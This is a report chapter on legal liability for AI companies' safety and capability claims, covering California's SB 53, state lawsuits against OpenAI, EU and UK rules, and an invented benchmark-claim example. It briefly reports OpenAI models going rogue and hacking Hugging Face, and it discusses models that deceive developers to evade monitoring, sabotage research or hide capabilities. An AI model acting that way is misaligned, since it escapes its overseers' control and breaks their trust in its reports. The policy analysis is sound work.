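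California is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to only $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), but courts can also count misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

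OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps came after the attack, so they don't rebut the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading.

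All of these claims are still allegations, and most concern safety practices rather than what the models can do. The case still affects capability statements because California uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. The state argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this cyberattack because it had been warning about AI-powered ones for nearly a decade.

Other states have also sued OpenAI. In June, Florida sued the company and Sam Altman, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges, among other things, that OpenAI played down ChatGPT's tendency to make dangerous errors. This comes closer than anything in California's suit to a complaint that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's abilities. Eight more states sued in October, mainly over harm to children and misleading assurances about safety (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT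 safety risks* (2026)).

### Customers and competitors

Companies and individuals can also sue over false advertising, but they usually have to prove more than a regulator does.

| Who sues | Main US law | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act | The claim was likely to mislead, or had no reasonable basis | Court or agency orders; fines mainly for breaking an order |
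| State attorneys general | State consumer protection laws | In California, that the public was likely to be deceived | Orders, fines, refunds |
| Consumers | State consumer protection laws, warranty | Usually that they lost money because of the claim | Refunds or damages |
| Competitors | Lanham Act | A false or misleading claim cost them sales or reputation | Orders, damages, sometimes the advertiser's profits |
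| Business customers | Warranty, negligent misrepresentation | The claim was part of the deal, or they reasonably relied on a careless falsehood | Damages, within the contract's limits |

Competitors are well placed to catch a false benchmark claim because they have the experts, the computing power and a reason to check it. The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and advertising, lets them sue, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that consumers can't sue under it.

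A competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC only has to show that the advertiser lacks evidence for it. A rival of the invented company could run the model on the benchmark once per task, get 62% and argue that the 80% claim is literally false. The company would reply that it did reach 80%. If the judge found the claim ambiguous, the rival would probably need a survey to show how buyers understood it. The comparison with engineers might be just as hard to attack, because the rival would have to pay engineers to do the work and hope they beat the model.

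Developers may also hesitate to sue one another because a defendant could countersue over the benchmark scores that the plaintiff has advertised. A cheaper option is to complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising. In April 2025, it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in its advertising for Apple Intelligence, because some of the features shown had not been released. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it. The division can't fine companies, but it can refer those that ignore its recommendations to the FTC.

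A business that bought the invented company's model might sue for breach of warranty. Under the commercial code that most states have adopted, a factual statement about goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The claim "resolves 80%" could qualify, though courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods. The customer could also sue for negligent misrepresentation if it reasonably relied on false information that the company carelessly provided.

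The contract may limit the customer to recovering little of its loss. Suppose the customer gave the model 1,000 issues, expected it to fix 800 and got 620. If each of the 180 issues in the shortfall took $300 of an engineer's time, the customer lost $54,000. But software contracts commonly disclaim any promise not written into them and cap damages at a year's fees. A customer that paid $20,000 a year might recover no more than that. A careful buyer would write the 80% figure and a definition of "resolves" into the contract before signing.

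Customers and advocacy groups have begun to test these theories in court. A business owner is suing OpenAI over faulty legal guidance from ChatGPT, and the Daily Journal reports that she relies on California and Colorado consumer law as well as breach of contract. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation, including a nonprofit, can meet this test if it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the practice it is challenging.

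### The UK and the EU

British and European rules resemble the FTC's, but put more of the burden of proof on the advertiser. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. For a large developer, such a fine could be far larger than any penalty the FTC can impose for a first offence.

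The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded regulator, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for factual claims before publishing them. Its code also covers advertising to businesses, so it would apply to the invented company even if the company sold only to software firms. The authority can make a company withdraw an advertisement but cannot impose fines.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims and omissions aimed at consumers, and a separate directive covers advertising to businesses. Under both, national authorities or courts can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The invented company would have to produce its test records to defend its 80% figure, whereas in the US a competitor challenging the figure would have to do the testing.

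Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case under these rules against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. It thought DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian. Because the authority objected to what DeepSeek left out, the case shows that a chatbot company can face action in Europe even if it never advertises an accuracy rate. The new warnings may not protect users, since such labels did little to change people's behaviour in the experiments on flattering chatbots.

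## AI safety statutes that forbid false statements

Several recent laws require AI developers to report their models' dangers to a safety agency and forbid them from misleading people about those dangers. The first such law in the US, California's SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Securities and consumer law also punish companies that mislead investors and customers, but they don't require these reports.

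### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

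Large frontier developers have four main duties:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. It has to explain how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risks from models they use internally.
- With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card can serve this purpose.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
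- They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but for each model they need to publish only basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses.

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds at the time.

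The ban extends beyond official reports, and its wording could cover a launch post or an interview. It also applies to exaggerated danger, so a company that invented a catastrophic risk to advertise its model's power would break the law, as would one that hid a real risk. Most capability statements, such as "resolves 80% of real software issues", fall outside the ban because they have nothing to do with catastrophe.

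Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but could not be fined under that clause.

### What legislators removed

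SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators then weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| Penalties up to $10 million | Penalties up to $1 million |
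| Large developers defined by revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| No exception to the ban for good-faith statements | Exception for statements that were honest and reasonable |
| Public risk assessments for models used internally | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection for certain employees only |

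The change to the rules on internal models matters most for understatement, since outsiders can't test those models. Under the earlier version, the public could have compared a company's risk assessment of an internal model with what its executives were telling legislators. Now only state officials with a specific need to know can see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Legislators justified the secrecy by noting that these reports could contain information that threatens public safety.

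Without audits, officials also have few ways to check the information they receive. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable to the law and describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. But it still concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

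Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53's incident reporting rules did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

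A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

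### The invented company's report under SB 53

Suppose the invented company is a large frontier developer. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 75% of the benchmark's tasks, because such a model might be able to carry out major cyberattacks by itself. The company reports to the Office of Emergency Services that its model scored 62% and is therefore below the threshold.

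Whether this is misleading depends on how many attempts per task the framework specifies. If it specifies one, the report is accurate, although the threshold is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. If it specifies eight, the report is false, because the model solves 80% of the tasks with that many. If it doesn't specify a number, the attorney general could call the report a half-truth, and the company could reply that its framework was ambiguous.

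The company would have trouble relying on the good-faith exception because it had advertised the 80%. If the safety staff who wrote the report never saw the advertisement, they would have been honest, but the attorney general could still argue that it was unreasonable to rule out a danger without asking whether anyone had run the model more than once.

If the company had reported the 62% only as a measure of coding skill, with no connection to catastrophic risk, the ban wouldn't apply.

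The attorney general might also never learn of the report. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to other agencies, but it has no such clause for summaries of internal risk. The attorney general would most likely hear about the report from an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe their employer has violated the law and tell the attorney general. Someone in marketing who noticed the two figures would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

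### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 also depended on an ambiguous threshold. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Within a week, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore the law.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, which calls for safeguards before a model at that level is released. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, listed these as security controls, safeguards against misuse if the public can use the model, and "probably" safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research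 or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards for internal use. It had meant to require them only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and promised to clarify the framework later.

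OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not adequately safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would therefore have struggled to argue that it already had them.

Critics rejected OpenAI's reading. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, as writing that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. The Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the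 wording clear. However, the word "probably" in the earlier analysis suggests that at least one careful reader had been less certain.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation appears to be public as of early December 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns later incidents.

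### How a judgement about capability decided the legal question

Critics read the framework as requiring the safeguards once OpenAI classified the model as High, but OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself judged.

The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked the ability. But the same system card includes contrary evidence from CAISI, the US government's testers, who observed the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't settle the question, because experts had set up those tasks, and sabotaging research without being noticed would require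 other skills.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

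Understating a model's abilities can therefore become a legal defense. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, on the resulting incentive. Karnofsky wrote that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it.

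The good-faith exception covers only statements, so OpenAI's claim to have complied might be lawful even if it was wrong, provided the claim was honest and reasonable. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception for it. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if it had sincerely misunderstood its own rules.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

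A later allegation depends less on judging what a model can do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

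OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular rules. But if OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken a promise in the newer framework. If it assigned them without publishing them, it may have breached the duty to summarize its risk assessments. Its best defense is probably that its published evaluations covered the same risks in another form, though that is harder to argue in the case of loss of control.

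Google may have misstated which model powered its updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. In February 2026, the updated mode scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google gave a false answer about its compliance with its safety framework. The suspicion is unproven, and Google also said it had done additional safety evaluations.

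A company can avoid such disputes by promising less. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the legal document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law allows developers to do this because it specifies which subjects they must cover but sets no minimum standards.

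### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version is similar to SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law with similar elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

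The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its computing threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
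|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework and a report on each model | Summaries where needed to manage systemic risk |
| Confidential reports | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Catastrophic risks, normally every three months | Safety framework and a full report on each model |
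| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for misleading information | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

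The EU's fine is the only one in the table that grows with the size of the company. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. The invented company's report fits the word "incomplete" well. The code also requires developers to test their models with elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could manage, and a single attempt would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

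Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized staff reports about catastrophic risk, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). State officials don't automatically receive these summaries, but a director who has read one can no longer plausibly claim that nobody had raised the problems it describes.

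As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the pending bills on frontier AI, but a federal law could override parts of these state laws.

### When required reports contradict public claims

When a company must describe its models to regulators, investors and prosecutors may later compare those descriptions with the company's advertising. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, warn companies about two kinds of mismatch.

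One is a difference in scope. In their example, a company's transparency report describes an incident-reporting system that covers only one family of models. Its chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting for all AI systems that customers build on those models. The report is accurate, but it shows that the chief executive's claim is too broad.

A company can also use a term in a different sense from the one its audience understands. Suppose a developer's agents break into another company's computers, causing $2 million of damage but no injuries, and the developer tells investors that it has had "no critical safety incidents". That may be correct under SB 53's narrow definition, but most investors would take it to mean that nothing as serious as the break-in had happened. If the developer had reported the break-in to the EU as a serious incident, that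 report would be good evidence that its statement to investors was misleading.

Courts have made such comparisons before. In the securities case over Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, the judge compared what the company told the public about a crash with the fuller account that came from regulators.

Confidentiality limits this benefit. The invented company's customers can't compare its 80% with the 62% in a report they aren't allowed to see, and investors might get the report only after a judge lets their lawsuit proceed. Regulators could do more by comparing confidential reports with public claims, but SB 53 doesn't require them to.

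### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment restricts these laws because they punish some statements and compel others. The government has the most freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, so a law that punishes false safety claims on a sales page is easy to defend.

An executive's essay on whether AI might destroy humanity is closer to political debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that the government may not punish a statement merely because it is false. SB 53 is narrower than that law because it covers only developers' material falsehoods about their own models and risk management. It also excuses honest, reasonable mistakes. Even so, a court would probably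 be more willing to uphold the ban for a mandatory report than for a newspaper interview.

States have more freedom to compel disclosure when the information is plainly factual. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to include factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought those reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

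A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise compels it to give opinions about catastrophe. California could reply that developers choose their own thresholds and need only report the assessments they have done. The state would find it easier to defend requiring a test score, which is a fact, than a statement such as "this model poses no catastrophic risk", which is partly a judgement.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged a related California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The company argued that the law compelled it to speak and exposed its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. The judge did not make a final decision on whether the law is valid, and xAI appealed, as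 Pao and colleagues note. The ruling gives some support to mandatory reports about AI, but a list of data sources is much more clearly factual than a forecast of catastrophe.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected in a comment that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk. A company that never mentions the subject in interviews or blog posts can't mislead anyone about it. This incentive might be strongest when a company's honest view is unpopular, since critics would be quick to call it misleading.

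The objection is weaker because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summarize their risk assessments with every new model, and they can face a penalty for publishing nothing. The good-faith exception protects staff who give an honest and reasonable opinion that later proves wrong. A maximum penalty of $1 million is also unlikely to silence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

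Companies can stay silent wherever the law doesn't require them to speak. An executive can decline to discuss an internal model in an interview, and companies have no duty to report on most of the abilities they advertise. The statutes also can't stop a company from writing as little as possible in the documents it must publish, as Anthropic may have done in its separate legal framework. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a precise definition. A company that followed this advice might replace "62% on the first attempt" with "strong coding performance", which would lower its legal risk but give readers much less information.

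Nobody seems to have measured whether developers have disclosed less since SB 53 took effect, but the risk of vagueness is still a good reason to specify what a report must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because AI changes too quickly for legislators to set technical standards. Regulators can still ask for the number of attempts, the tools used and the result that would have triggered more safeguards without deciding how safe a model must be. A duty to report those facts would have forced the invented company to explain its 62%, and the ban on false statements would then have made it risky to leave out the 80%.
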